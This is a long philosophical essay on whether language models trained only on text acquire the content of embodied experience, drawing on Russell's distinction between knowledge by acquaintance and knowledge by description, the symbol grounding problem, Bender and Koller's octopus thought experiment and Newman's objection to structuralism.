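# Can text pass on embodied experience? Knowledge by acquaintance, knowledge by description and language models

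## The argument that text carries embodied experience, and the reply that it carries only descriptions

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it. The text it learns from is written by people with bodies, such as novelists, nurses, cooks and climbers, and much of it is about what they have felt, seen and done. A language model has never burned a hand or tasted a lemon, yet it can write at length about burns and lemons and get most of it right. The field remains deeply divided over whether a language model understands what it writes, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

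Long before language models existed, Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance, a direct awareness of a thing such as a colour or a pain, from knowledge by description, which is knowing a thing only as whatever fits certain words. According to the second-hand argument, a model trained on the writing of embodied people thereby acquires the content of their embodied experience. The usual reply is that text gives the model only knowledge by description, and does not pass on the writers' acquaintance, skill or full grasp of words like "red" and "sore".

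### How a model learns from text

Before training begins, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, set out what happens next. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares this forecast with the token that the writer in fact put there. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

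loss = −log P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a sentence runs "she touched the stove and burned her", and the next word is "hand". A model that gave "hand" a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent then shifts the model's internal numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on more text. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, according to figures collected in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), and a large language model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many.

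The model receives only tokens, never the stove itself. Each token is represented by its position in a list, which Gomes and Shyam write as a row of zeros with a single 1. Any two of these rows are equally far apart, so at first "hot" is no nearer to "scalding" than to "Tuesday". Anything the model learns about heat has to come from the other words that appear around "hot".

Much simpler methods than this already recover a surprising amount. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, describe work from the 1990s in which Martin Redington, Nick Chater and Steven Finch analysed 2.1 million words of speech to children. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted which of 150 very frequent words appeared within two places on either side. These counts were enough to sort nouns from verbs. A later analysis found small groups of words with related meanings,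 including a group of foods. "Playdough" was in that group because small children eat it and adults' speech to them reflects this. The method had picked up a bodily habit from nothing more than counts of neighbouring words.

### The second-hand argument

The argument has no standard statement. Its parts lie scattered among writers who mostly want to defend something narrower. Put together, they come to this:

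1. People with bodies put the content of their experience into words.
2. The texts they write preserve that content.
3. A learner that models those texts well enough acquires the content they preserve.

So a language model that models human writing well enough has the content of embodied experience, at second hand.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) supply the first two premises almost in passing in *The Singleton Fallacy*. They write that learning from language is learning about the world, because people use language to "communicate and store experiences, opinion, facts and knowledge". They were answering critics who had claimed that no amount of text could teach painting, and they saw no clear reason to agree.

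Gomes and Shyam defend the second premise at more length. They argue that centuries of writing, experiment and research have tied texts closely to the world, and that knowledge can pass through a chain of people and still be knowledge. They take an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Kepler inferred from the observations that planets move in ellipses, and Newton inferred the law of gravitation from Kepler's results. Newton's conclusion was knowledge even though he had not made Brahe's observations. But the example suits their argument because Newton needed positions and times from Brahe, which can be written down without loss. Nobody has shown that text can convey the taste of a lemon equally well, and Gomes and Shyam limit their case to knowledge that declarative sentences can express.

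The success of the models supports the third premise. In 1997 a program that used only counts of which words occurred in which documents scored 64.4% on the synonym questions of an English test for foreign students, about the same as non-native applicants to English-speaking universities. Later systems do far better. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen use the term "distributional paradox" for the fact that such models capture a wide range of facts about meaning even though they lack sensorimotor grounding, a link between words and the sensing, moving body that many scientists consider essential to human meaning.

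They respond by distinguishing two senses of "meaning". One is the shared patterns of use that let a community communicate. The other is whatever each speaker has in mind behind the words, including memories of handling the things in question. Models capture the shared patterns, and can do so without describing what any speaker has in mind, just as a theory of aerodynamics can be right about air without describing how anyone builds an aeroplane. But people with bodies formed those patterns over many generations of learners, so language becomes "partially grounded by proxy". If that is right, the third premise holds for the shared patterns but not for what each speaker has in mind.

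Horvath (2026), in *Words, Spaces and Generative AI*, uses a bolder phrase for the same inheritance, reporting that AI systems have "inherited phenomenology". Phenomenology is the character of experience as someone lives it. Horvath credits the term to "What Is It like to Be an AI?", a 2026 handbook chapter by Alexander Bie and Mark Grimshaw-Aagaard. The accompanying explanation is that the systems train on human data, which embed classifications and concepts that rest on human embodiment. This is much less than the phrase suggests, since a medical student can learn a classification of pains from a textbook without feeling any of them.

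### The same dependence as an objection

Other writers accept that models depend on human experience and count this against them. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary will find that each definition leads only to more characters. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen give a version for a program that stores words by their nearest neighbours. Looking up "cat" leads to "cats", "cats" leads to "felines", and "felines" leads back to "cats". A human reader can interpret these entries, but then their meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase of Harnad's quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

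*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad's remedy requires only a basic set of symbols to come from the senses, through internal copies of what a perceiver sees or hears and through the features the perceiver uses to sort things into kinds. Combinations of these symbols can then provide the rest of a language. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn from one sentence that a zebra looks like a striped horse. A language model has read that sentence too, but it has never seen a horse or stripes. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad still identifies direct sensorimotor grounding as what ChatGPT lacks.

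The best-known form of the objection is the octopus thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two castaways on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing of the surface taps the cable, learns to predict each castaway's replies with great accuracy, and begins to answer in place of one of them. The other castaway then asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and the conversations it has overheard have not prepared it for the question. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form, the marks and sounds of a language, has "a priori no way to learn meaning", where meaning is the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends by it.

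Sahlgren and Carlsson reply that the octopus in Bender and Koller's story has read too little. If it tapped the transatlantic internet cable for twenty years, they argue, it might well have something sensible to say about bears and sticks. Advice on bears is plentiful online, and language models now give it readily, which counts against Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would give itself away. It doesn't count against their thesis that the octopus would understand nothing even if it went undetected, because they hold that no amount of form alone can yield meaning.

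Gomes and Shyam dispute the thesis by asking how the octopus's access to the surface differs from human access to viruses or quarks. Nobody perceives a quark, yet physicists claim to know about quarks from numbers and graphs on a screen. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that knowing about a thing requires contact with it. The parallel is weaker for concepts. A physicist reading the screen already has concepts such as "heavy", "fast" and "collide", some of them since early childhood, while the octopus has to learn what every word about the surface means from other words about it.

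Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) give the fullest version of the objection in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They call the models' reliance on human writing "epistemic parasitism", an idea they credit to Harnad. In their formal scheme, a person reaches claims about the world by consulting and interpreting human writing, but also has an arrow labelled "experience" that runs directly from the person to the world. The model has no such arrow. Its route runs from a prompt through the trained weights to a string of tokens, which a human reader then interprets. They grant that words for causally related things tend to occur together, and that a model can exploit such patterns, but write that "inheritance is not possession". On their account, the model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that it is.

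This is harder to maintain than it looks. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France have it from testimony, that is, from what others told them or wrote, and Floridi and colleagues allow that such people know it. So a visit to Paris cannot be what the model is missing. They point instead to membership of a community whose members answer for what they claim, which may be a real difference but has little to do with bodies. Nor does the experience arrow play any part in their test of a sound answer. An answer passes if every proposition in it belongs to the set that an idealised person could draw from reliable writing:

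P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the situation of the person who asks. A model with no experience could in principle pass the test on every question. Floridi and colleagues think that in practice it will fail on some, because it has no independent way to check a plausible sentence against the world. Even if they are right about these errors, the model's correct answers might still carry knowledge.

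Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) stand between the two camps. They hold that common patterns of language use contain much of meaning and that models capture the outlines of those patterns. They consider this only part of meaning, since conscious experience also contributes to how people produce language. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that current models stand in relations to the world that suffice to ground their internal states, though they do not credit the models with knowing what they mean.

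### Five things that experience may give

Much of this disagreement comes from the phrase "the content of experience", which covers at least five different things. Consider a cook who burns a hand on a stove for the first time. The cook may come away with any of the following:

- truths, for instance that the stove was on and that burned skin blisters;
- structure, the pattern of relations among experiences, whatever they are like in themselves: a burn is more like a scald than like an itch, and worse than either a tickle or a chill;
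- concepts, the means of thinking about such things, among them perhaps a concept of this very kind of pain, which philosophers call a phenomenal concept and usually reserve for those who have had the experience or one like it;
- abilities, or know-how: to recognise the sensation next time, to imagine it, to snatch the hand away;
- acquaintance with the pain itself, while it lasts.

The replies to the second-hand argument address different things. Floridi and colleagues address truths when they deny that the model learns a fact about Paris. Bender and Koller address concepts, as do Xie and Alanwar, who compare language to a codebook. They say that words are the index numbers and that text holds these numbers and the relations among them, but each reader's senses supply the content. A model can therefore recover which entries lie close together and how they combine, but it has to guess what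 each entry contains from its neighbours.

That concession about structure is now common, and the remaining question is how complete the structure is. Xie and Alanwar note that people born blind agree with sighted people on most aspects of how animals look, but differ on colour. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report that the predecessors of today's models did badly on tests that separated words that are merely related, like "car" and "street", from words that are similar in meaning, like "car" and "automobile". They did even worse on verbs. One possible reason is that how an action feels to perform is less public than how an object looks, so people's writing reflects it less.

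Defenders of the argument most readily concede that text does not pass on abilities. Gomes and Shyam accept that a language model does not know how to ride a bicycle. Sahlgren and Carlsson imagine a brain in a vat that has read everything ever written about painting, bears and sticks, and later receives a body. They ask whether it would learn anything new on picking up a brush. They answer that language was enough if understanding means structural knowledge, but that if it means performing the action, the brain must also acquire motor skills and connect them to words. They recognise that this is close to the case of Mary, the imaginary scientist who knows every fact about colour but has never seen any, and choose not to go further. Their account therefore leaves out acquaintance and will not satisfy a critic who cares about it.

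How far the second-hand argument succeeds depends largely on how the five are related. If grasping certain truths requires the right concept, and having that concept requires the experience, then a learner that lacks acquaintance also lacks the concept and those truths, and the argument fails in many cases. If instead a new experience brings only acquaintance and some abilities, a reader who has never had it may not be missing any truths.

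### Why models trained only on text make the cleaner test

The leading models of 2026 train on images and sound as well as text. Xie and Alanwar explain that most such systems convert pictures, audio and even robot movements into tokens before a language model processes them. When one of these systems describes a sunset well, nobody can tell how much it learned from people's words and how much from photographs. Studying what words can pass on therefore requires a text-only model, one that is trained only on text, receives only text as input and does not control a body.

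Floridi and colleagues think the additions change nothing. They argue that a photograph of a coffee cup is a representation people made with a device, and that a robot's sensor readings are representations too. But a human brain also works from signals, which come from the eyes and skin. If signals from a retina count as contact with the world and signals from a camera do not, the difference is presumably the experience that accompanies the retina's signals. Floridi and colleagues do refer here to "experiential access", which moves their objection from knowledge of truths to acquaintance. They leave open whether a future machine with a richer bodily link to the world might qualify.

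A text-only model is a clean case but hard to examine. *Language models and the ineffable* (Trott) points out that anyone who tests such a model must put both the question and the right answer into words, and a model could in principle have learned from words whatever people can put into words. A perfect score would therefore not show that nothing is missing. A gap is better sought where people struggle to say what they experience, which puts the first premise in doubt.

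Trott's examples are faces, smells, mystical states and pain. English speakers agree much less on words for odours than on words for sights, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name odours as consistently as anything they see. What text leaves out may therefore depend on who wrote it. Pain is harder to put into words. Elaine Scarry, whose book *The Body in Pain* Trott draws on, held that it actively destroys language. Doctors have nevertheless made some progress with a questionnaire that offers patients groups of words to choose from. One group is "flickering", "quivering", "pulsing", "throbbing" and "beating", and a patient's choice from it tells the doctor that the pain has a rhythm and roughly how strong the beat is. A doctor who has never had such a pain can learn that much from the form, and so could a language model.

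## Bismarck known from books: Russell's two kinds of knowledge

A doctor who reads on a form that a patient's pain throbs learns a truth about the pain, while the patient feels the pain itself. Bertrand Russell gave the classic account of this difference in his 1911 paper *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, and restated it for general readers in chapter 5 of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). His main example was Otto von Bismarck, the first Chancellor of the German Empire, whom nearly all of Russell's readers knew only through other people's words. Any knowledge a language model may have of Bismarck also comes only through other people's words.

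### Acquaintance and description

Russell begins the 1912 chapter with a table. Someone who sees and touches it is directly aware of a colour, a shape, a hardness and a smoothness, which Russell calls sense-data. He calls this direct awareness acquaintance, and it does not depend on inference or knowledge of truths. The person may then say that the colour is brown and rather dark. These are truths about the colour, but in Russell's view they do not improve the person's knowledge of the colour itself, which was complete at first sight.

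In his 1911 paper, Russell describes acquaintance as a relation between a subject and an object. Someone is acquainted with a thing when the thing is presented to them. He preferred the word "acquaintance" because it keeps the subject in view.

Acquaintance is also logically independent of knowing truths, although Russell thought it rash to assume that people ever have one without the other. Uriah Kriegel infers from this in *Knowledge-by-Acquaintance First* that acquaintance alone is knowing a thing without knowing it *as* anything, because to classify a thing as brown, a person has to know that it is brown.

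Russell's list of things with which we are acquainted is short:

- sense-data, such as the brown of the table;
- things we remember having sensed;
- our own mental states, such as a desire for food;
- universals, which are general qualities and relations such as whiteness, brotherhood or *before*;
- probably, though not certainly, the self.

The list leaves out physical objects and other people's minds. Someone looking at a table can doubt that it exists, since they might be dreaming, but they can't doubt that they are having this experience of brown. So even someone leaning on the table knows it only as "the physical object which causes such-and-such sense-data". Russell's distinction is easy to confuse with the everyday one between what people have witnessed and what they have heard about. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) gives "that chair" as an expression for an object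 of acquaintance, which fits the ordinary meaning of "acquaintance" but not Russell's. Colin McGinn, in *Knowledge of Things*, suspects that the everyday contrast between seeing and being told has made Russell's contrast seem more plausible than it should.

The difference matters for the second-hand argument. If the complaint against a language model is that it knows tables and chancellors only by description, the same is true of everybody on Russell's account. The model is worse off than a person only if it has no acquaintance with anything.

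Russell defines knowledge by description through phrases of the form "the so-and-so". As Ian Proops puts it in *Russellian Acquaintance Revisited* (2014), a person knows a thing by description if and only if it is the only thing with some property and the person knows that exactly one thing has that property. For instance, we can know that the candidate with the most votes will be elected without knowing which candidate that is.

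Behind the definition stands a piece of logic, Russell's theory of descriptions. He analysed a sentence of the form "the F is G" as

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

or in words: something is F, nothing else is F, and that thing is G. Take "the first Chancellor of the German Empire was an astute diplomatist". F is the property of being first Chancellor, G is the property of being an astute diplomatist, and Bismarck does not appear in the formula at all. A person can therefore have the whole thought without ever having been in touch with the man.

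### How far away Bismarck is

Russell sets out a series of cases, each further removed from acquaintance than the last. In the first, Bismarck thinks about himself. If people are acquainted with themselves, he could do this directly, without a description.

A friend of Bismarck's knew him indirectly, by being acquainted with certain sights and sounds and correctly connecting them with a body and a mind. A reader of history is further removed but still counts as knowing who Bismarck was. Such a reader has what Russell calls a "more or less vague mass of historical knowledge", usually far more than is needed to pick out one man.

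The man in the iron mask, a French prisoner whose identity remains disputed, is further removed from our acquaintance. We know that he existed and several things about him that do not follow from his having worn a mask, but we do not know who he was. The longest-lived of men is the furthest removed. Somebody must fit this description, but we know nothing about him except what follows from it, such as that no man has lived longer.

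For Russell, Bismarck is less remote from us than "the longest-lived of men" because the thought of Bismarck is tied at some point to a particular thing with which the thinker is acquainted. For a reader of history, the tie is "usually a testimony heard or read". The description "the longest-lived of men" consists entirely of universals and has no such tie.

Russell explains how the friend and the reader can talk to each other even though they have different descriptions in mind. Both descriptions fit one man, so both point to a single proposition about him, which only Bismarck could have in mind directly. The others know that this proposition is true, but they do not know the proposition itself. Putting a writer's toothache in Bismarck's place gives a modest version of the second-hand argument. A reader can learn from the text that certain things are true of the toothache, but only the writer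 can think of it directly. The reader may still know more truths about it than the writer does. Russell remarks elsewhere in the 1912 book, in a passage that Proops quotes, that a dentist who does not feel a patient's toothache can tell the patient about its cause.

### The principle of acquaintance

Russell held that every proposition we can understand must be "composed wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted". So to understand a description of Bismarck, a reader who has never met him must still be acquainted with the constituents of that description.

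In the 1911 paper, Russell supports this principle with a theory of judgment. When someone judges that A loves B, a relation holds between four terms: the person judging, A, loving and B. These terms are the things themselves, not ideas of them. Since nobody can make a judgment without knowing what it is about, the mind must be acquainted with each term. When it isn't, as with Julius Caesar, a description takes the place of the missing term. In a note added in 1917, Russell said Ludwig Wittgenstein had persuaded him that this account was too simple, though he thought the argument still held. Otherwise, he mostly relied on the principle being evident to anyone who understood it, which gives a reader who doubts it little reason to accept it.

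Russell meant the principle, severe as it looks, partly to relax a stricter limit on what we can think about. Proops traces it to notes of 1903 and argues that its target was William James, who seemed to hold that we can think only about particular things with which we are or have been acquainted. James dismissed a blind person's knowledge of the colour blue as "hollow and inadequate". Russell agreed that thought must start from acquaintance, but he held that we can also think about things we have never been acquainted with. For example, we know that the solar system has a centre of mass at any given moment, though nobody has ever been acquainted with that point.

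On James's view, then, the second-hand argument fails for every kind of experience the reader has not had, while on Russell's it fails only where the reader cannot build a suitable description. A person born blind could think of blue as "the colour that sighted people see in a clear sky". The word "colour" would need a description too, perhaps "the kind of property that eyes detect and fingers do not", and so on until every part was something the person was acquainted with.

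### What this does to the second-hand argument

Defenders of the second-hand argument can find a good deal of support in Russell. He says the chief importance of description is that it lets us "pass beyond the limits of our private experience", and he accepts written testimony as one way to do so. He adds that we also know many universals only by description. Someone who has eaten other fruit but never a pineapple can think about the taste that pineapples have. A text-only model has read more about Bismarck than any historian could, and Russell's stages of removal from acquaintance do not obviously put it further from him than the historian is.

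The difficulty is that the historian already has experience to draw on. Russell notes that the word "German" will remind one reader of travels in Germany and another of the country's shape on a map. Every reader he considers has seen, wanted and remembered things, and can use some of that experience to understand each word. A learner with no acquaintance at all would have no such experience to use. Kriegel points out that, on Russell's view, this learner could not know a single truth.

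Russell requires "the mind in question" to be acquainted with the terms of its judgments, so a defender cannot substitute the acquaintance of the people who wrote the texts for the reader's. On his account, we therefore cannot infer that a learner with no acquaintance of its own acquires what texts preserve.

How much this should worry anyone depends on how much of Russell they accept. Kriegel, who is sympathetic, says that virtually nobody since Russell has defended the claim that all knowledge of truths depends on acquaintance. Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge later argued that speakers can refer to things without having an identifying description of them, which weakens the case for requiring acquaintance with a description's parts. McGinn gives a milder version of Russell's claim in another essay, *Acquaintance Knowledge*, which drops Russell's word "wholly" but keeps the idea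 that the knowledge we can pass on rests on knowledge that we cannot. Even on this version, defenders of the second-hand argument would have to say what the learner's own share is.

### Tokens and universals

A language model might be acquainted with the text itself. The least informative description of Caesar that Russell mentions is "the man whose name was *Julius Caesar*", where the name is just "a noise or shape with which we are acquainted". A reader's connection to Bismarck is similarly thin, because written testimony is a set of marks. A text-only model receives tokens instead of marks. If it is acquainted with those tokens, it has much the same kind of connection to Bismarck as the reader.

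A model first responds internally to a token without anything we would ordinarily call an inference. That isn't enough for acquaintance, since a coin also reaches the inside of a vending machine without an inference. Russell also requires awareness and a subject that has it, but he says almost nothing about what awareness is. Proops shows that in Russell's notes of 1903, acquaintance with a thing meant only having an idea that designates it. A model could pass that test if its internal states designate anything.

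Some recent theories would also make the test easier to pass. *Knowledge of things* (Matt Duncan, 2018) treats awareness as unanalysable, but leaves room for accounts such as Fred Dretske's and Michael Tye's, which explain it as a kind of tracking. On their account, being conscious of a thing means being in a state that varies with the thing's presence and is ready for use in thought. A model's internal states vary with its tokens, and its later processing uses those states. If that processing counts as thought, then on the tracking account the model is aware of its tokens. Anyone who finds this hard to believe can take it as an objection to that account.

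If the model does pass, it has the name in "the man whose name was Bismarck", but it still needs acquaintance with the universals that "man" and "name" stand for, and the token for "man" is only another shape. Russell says that people become aware of the universal yellow once they have seen enough yellow things and have enough intelligence. A model trained only on text has seen no yellow things, however often the word "yellow" appears in its corpus.

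Relations are the universals that a text-only model is most likely to grasp, if it can grasp any. Russell argues that we must be acquainted with the relation *before* itself, and not only with cases of it, because we know a general truth about it: if one thing is before a second and the second before a third, the first is before the third. Text is full of order, repetition and resemblance, although a model receives word order as a set of positions and not as one event following another. A model that grasped such relations might know yellow by description, as the quality that has certain relations to green, blue and the rest. But relations alone may not be enough to single anything out, a problem Russell met later when Max Newman objected to his claim that we know only the structure of the physical world.

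### Is acquaintance knowledge?

Russell assumed that being acquainted with a thing means knowing it. If he was wrong, a learner who has no acquaintance with something may lack an experience without lacking any knowledge.

Two early critics, whose work Kriegel has recovered, attacked Russell on this point. In 1917 Dawes Hicks denied that people are ever purely passive receivers of what is "given" to them, since even the crudest sensing involves comparing and telling apart. Two years later Beatrice Edgell argued that a purely passive state, if it existed, would not be knowledge. Wilfrid Sellars made the best-known attack on the given in 1956. He held that to call a state knowledge is to place it among reasons, where it can justify what someone says. Kriegel illustrates the problem with the difference between asserting "the table is brown" and blurting out "brown table". Only the assertion can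 give a listener a reason to believe something. Acquaintance seems like the blurt if it involves no claim about how things are. But if it does involve a claim, that claim needs justification, and acquaintance can no longer be the foundation that Russell wanted.

Tim Crane has raised a different doubt, which Proops reports and finds serious. Knowing a thing in the ordinary sense, as one knows New York, involves knowing some truths about it, comes in degrees and lasts when one is thinking of something else. Russell's acquaintance with a patch of colour need not involve knowing any truths about it, does not come in degrees (at least in his view of 1914) and may end when the person looks away. McGinn argues that even a sensation has to be represented in the mind before anyone can know it, so acquaintance and description are not two fundamentally different ways of knowing. If he is right, someone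 who wants to separate what the patient knows from what the doctor knows needs a better reason than Russell's.

Kriegel answers Sellars that a state can justify a belief by showing instead of telling. If I believe that I am sad and am acquainted with the sadness that makes the belief true, the sadness itself supports the belief. He sees that this is too simple. Suppose a disorder makes Sam always believe that she is sad. Today she is sad, but she mistakes the feeling for irritability. Her acquaintance with the sadness does not justify her standing belief, because she does not connect the two. Richard Fumerton therefore requires acquaintance with the fact, the thought and the fit between them.

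Another old puzzle concerns a hen with 48 speckles on one side. Someone who sees the hen is presumably acquainted with an experience of 48 speckles, yet cannot tell it from an experience of 47. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the distinction treats this as perhaps the most influential problem for the idea that acquaintance provides a specially secure kind of knowledge. Duncan uses almost the same case in favour of acquaintance. He sees each of the 48 books on his shelves, with its colour and its place in the row, but has no idea how many there are. He concludes that he knows the books without knowing *that* there are 48. The two uses of the example are compatible, because seeing 48 things could still be a kind of knowledge in itself even though it is a poor basis for a belief about their number.

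Duncan's main evidence comes from action. A man crosses a crowded restaurant to reach a friend, shifting his leg a few inches to miss a chair and turning by an exact angle to get round a table. Duncan thinks that only knowledge explains the man's success, and that the man could not put this knowledge into sentences. For Duncan, the man's knowledge of the chairs, the gaps and the waiter in his path consists in being aware of them. The example is persuasive as an account of successful movement, but a critic could say that the man has accurate perception and keep the word "knowledge" for truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* makes a similar point and calls the issue "largely terminological".

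Others think the dispute is about more than the word "knowledge". Grzankowski and Tye (2019), in *What acquaintance teaches*, hold that to be acquainted with something is to know it, and that this is knowledge of an object, not of a proposition. Markunas (2024) suggests that the dispute arises because knowledge is not a single uniform kind. He thinks that the word has several senses, all of which have to be understood through a central one, and that acquaintance is a form of knowledge with its own principles. Atiq (2026), in *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance*, is still puzzled by how a state that rests on no evidence and is not under rational control could count as knowledge.

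The examples most relevant to text compare someone who has met a thing with someone who has only been told about it. Kriegel collects two of them in *What Is Knowledge by Acquaintance?* In the first, adapted from Chris Ranalli, two people believe there are parrots on a university campus. One has seen the parrots, while the other relies on testimony exactly as reliable as eyesight. Most people feel that the one who saw them is better placed, and Ranalli explains this by a contact with reality that testimony does not provide. But the feeling may come from our experience of ordinary testimony, which is less reliable and less informative than eyesight.

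The second example, from Anna Giustina, removes that worry because the two people in it have the same true and justified beliefs about the taste of mango, though only one of them has tasted it. Giustina judges that the taster knows something more, the taste itself. Yet her example allows that a person can have all these beliefs without having tasted mango, which many critics of language models would not grant. There may be one truth that the non-taster cannot reach, the one the taster thinks while attending to the taste: "mango tastes like *this*". Kriegel replies on Giustina's behalf that "this" points to what the taster already knows by acquaintance, so the extra truth depends on the acquaintance and cannot replace it.

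## A blind man told about a picture: knowing only the structure of experience

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell set a tighter limit on what we can know than he had in his chapter on Bismarck. He now held that we know what our own experiences are like, but only the structure of the physical events that cause them. The mathematician Max Newman wrote in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that, on this view, what we know about things we do not perceive is "the kind of things a blind man could be told about a picture".

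We can tell a blind man a lot about a picture, such as how many people are in it, who stands next to whom and who is tallest. Many critics of the second-hand argument accept that text passes on structure in this way. If they are right, a text-only model might know about colour and pain roughly what the blind man knows about the picture. But Newman proved that anyone who knows only the structure of something knows almost nothing about it.

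### Why structure seemed to be enough

Russell reasoned from differences in experience to differences in its causes. Someone who sees red and green side by side can infer that two different stimuli have reached the eye. Notes of different pitch form a series, so the stimuli must form a series too, ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch. The listener learns the order of the stimuli but not what that property is in itself.

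Russell had already applied this idea to language in 1919. In a passage quoted in Demopoulos and Friedman's *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, he compares the world of appearances with a hidden world of the same structure. Every statement that people can communicate, he writes, is true of both worlds or of neither, and any difference between them lies in what "always eludes words and baffles description". Rudolf Carnap similarly thought in 1928 that, because no two people have the same series of experiences, they could agree on what their words name only by describing structure.

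If Russell and Carnap were right, words pass on only structure, even between two sighted people. The second-hand argument then depends on how much a person or a model can know from structure alone.

### Newman's theorem

Newman begins by defining what it is for two systems to have the same structure. Take a set A whose members stand in some relation R, and a set B whose members stand in some relation S. The two systems have the same structure if we can pair each member of A with exactly one member of B, leaving none over, so that two members of A stand in R exactly when their partners stand in S. If f is the pairing, then for all x and y in A:

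R(x, y) ⇔ S(f(x), f(y))

Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each acquainted pair, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a dot is nothing like a person and a line is nothing like knowing someone.

The theorem is that any set can be given any structure that its size allows. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) gives a short general proof. Suppose a set U has the structure we want, and a set V has at least as many members as U. We pair each member of U with a different member of V. We then define a new relation on V: two members of V stand in it exactly when their partners in U stand in the original relation. The pairing preserves the original relation because we defined the new one that way. If U has several relations, we repeat the step for each.

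Four colours and four unrelated objects will show how little this requires. Arrange red, yellow, green and blue in a ring, so that each is next to two others. Red is not next to green, and yellow is not next to blue. Then pair the colours with objects:

| Colour | Object |
|---|---|
| red | trumpet |
| yellow | brick |
| green | postage stamp |
| blue | teaspoon |

If we carry "next to" across the pairing, we get a relation that holds between the trumpet and the brick, the brick and the stamp, the stamp and the teaspoon, and the teaspoon and the trumpet, and between no other pairs. The objects now form a ring with the same structure as the colours. Any four objects would have worked. Four objects make six pairs, and each pair can be joined or not, so there are 64 possible patterns. For every pattern, there is some relation that holds between exactly the pairs it joins.

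If we tell someone only that *there is some relation* under which certain things form a ring of four, they learn that there are four things and nothing else. Likewise, if we told the blind man only that the parts of the picture stood in some relation with a certain pattern, he would learn just the number of parts. He learns much more from a description that uses "next to" and "taller", because he knows what those words mean.

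### Attempts to keep the relation honest

The relation between the trumpet and the brick is only a list of pairs, so Newman considers whether Russell could rule out such "fictitious" relations and count only real ones. He imagines four events named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that joins a to each of the others and no other pair. This also looks like a mere list, but "named by letters from different alphabets" is a real relation that holds between exactly those pairs, although not one that anyone cares about.

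Russell might then insist that the relation be *important*. Newman replies that we can't compare the importance of relations if we know only which pairs they join. We would have to treat importance as a basic ingredient of the world, which he thought absurd. In the same year, Carnap came close to this by proposing to count only "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that someone could experience, and to make foundedness a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, since foundedness doesn't seem to be a logical concept.

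Votsis argues that the theorem is less damaging than it looks. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but if we count two collections of objects and get that total, we still learn something about those objects. Similarly, discovering a structure by investigation could be informative even though set theory guarantees that the objects have it. A count is informative because we know which objects we counted, and the discovery that hues form a ring is informative because we know that the relation is visual similarity. The reply therefore works for scientists, who usually know what they are measuring, but not for a learner who has no idea what the relation is.

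### What Russell conceded

In a letter to Newman on 24 April 1928, Russell admitted that Newman had shown his own claims that we know only the physical world's structure to be "either false or trivial". Russell said he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point".

Russell also explained that he had not meant what he wrote. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) reports that, in the rest of the letter, he said he had always assumed that our experiences and the events we do not perceive belong to one continuous space and time. An experience and an unperceived event could therefore be "co-punctual", which means roughly that they share a region. Russell thought that people could perceive this relation among their own experiences, so it was a specific relation they knew, rather than just *some* relation. Newman had suggested a similar solution, in which we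 know directly what it is for two events to be causally next to each other. But he warned that anyone who allows direct knowledge of one relation has to explain why we could not know other things directly too.

Scholars disagree about how much of his view Russell gave up. Demopoulos and Friedman think he abandoned the claim that our knowledge of the physical world is purely structural, but never explained where our non-structural knowledge of it comes from. Landini thinks Russell remained a structuralist and conceded only that he had been relying on the assumption that different experiences have different causes. Landini argues partly that Russell meant to include a "not" that is missing from the letter, though the typed original shows no sign of one. On either reading, Russell needed some link between experience and the world besides the mere existence of a relation.

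### Swapping the hues

The same problem arises for experience itself. Exchanging red with green and yellow with blue on the ring of colours leaves all neighbouring hues next to each other. Of the 24 ways to reassign the four hues, eight preserve the ring, including the one that changes nothing. A person whose experiences had been swapped in one of these ways from birth would call tomatoes red and agree with everyone else about which hues were neighbours. John Locke described a swap of this kind in the seventeenth century.

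Real colours are less symmetrical than this ring. The strongest yellow is lighter than the strongest blue, so someone whose yellow and blue were exchanged should disagree with others about which looks closer to white. Suppose the distances around the ring were 3 from red to yellow, 2 from yellow to green, 4 from green to blue and 5 from blue back to red. Any reassignment of the hues would then put at least one at the wrong distance from another, so no hue could take another's place.

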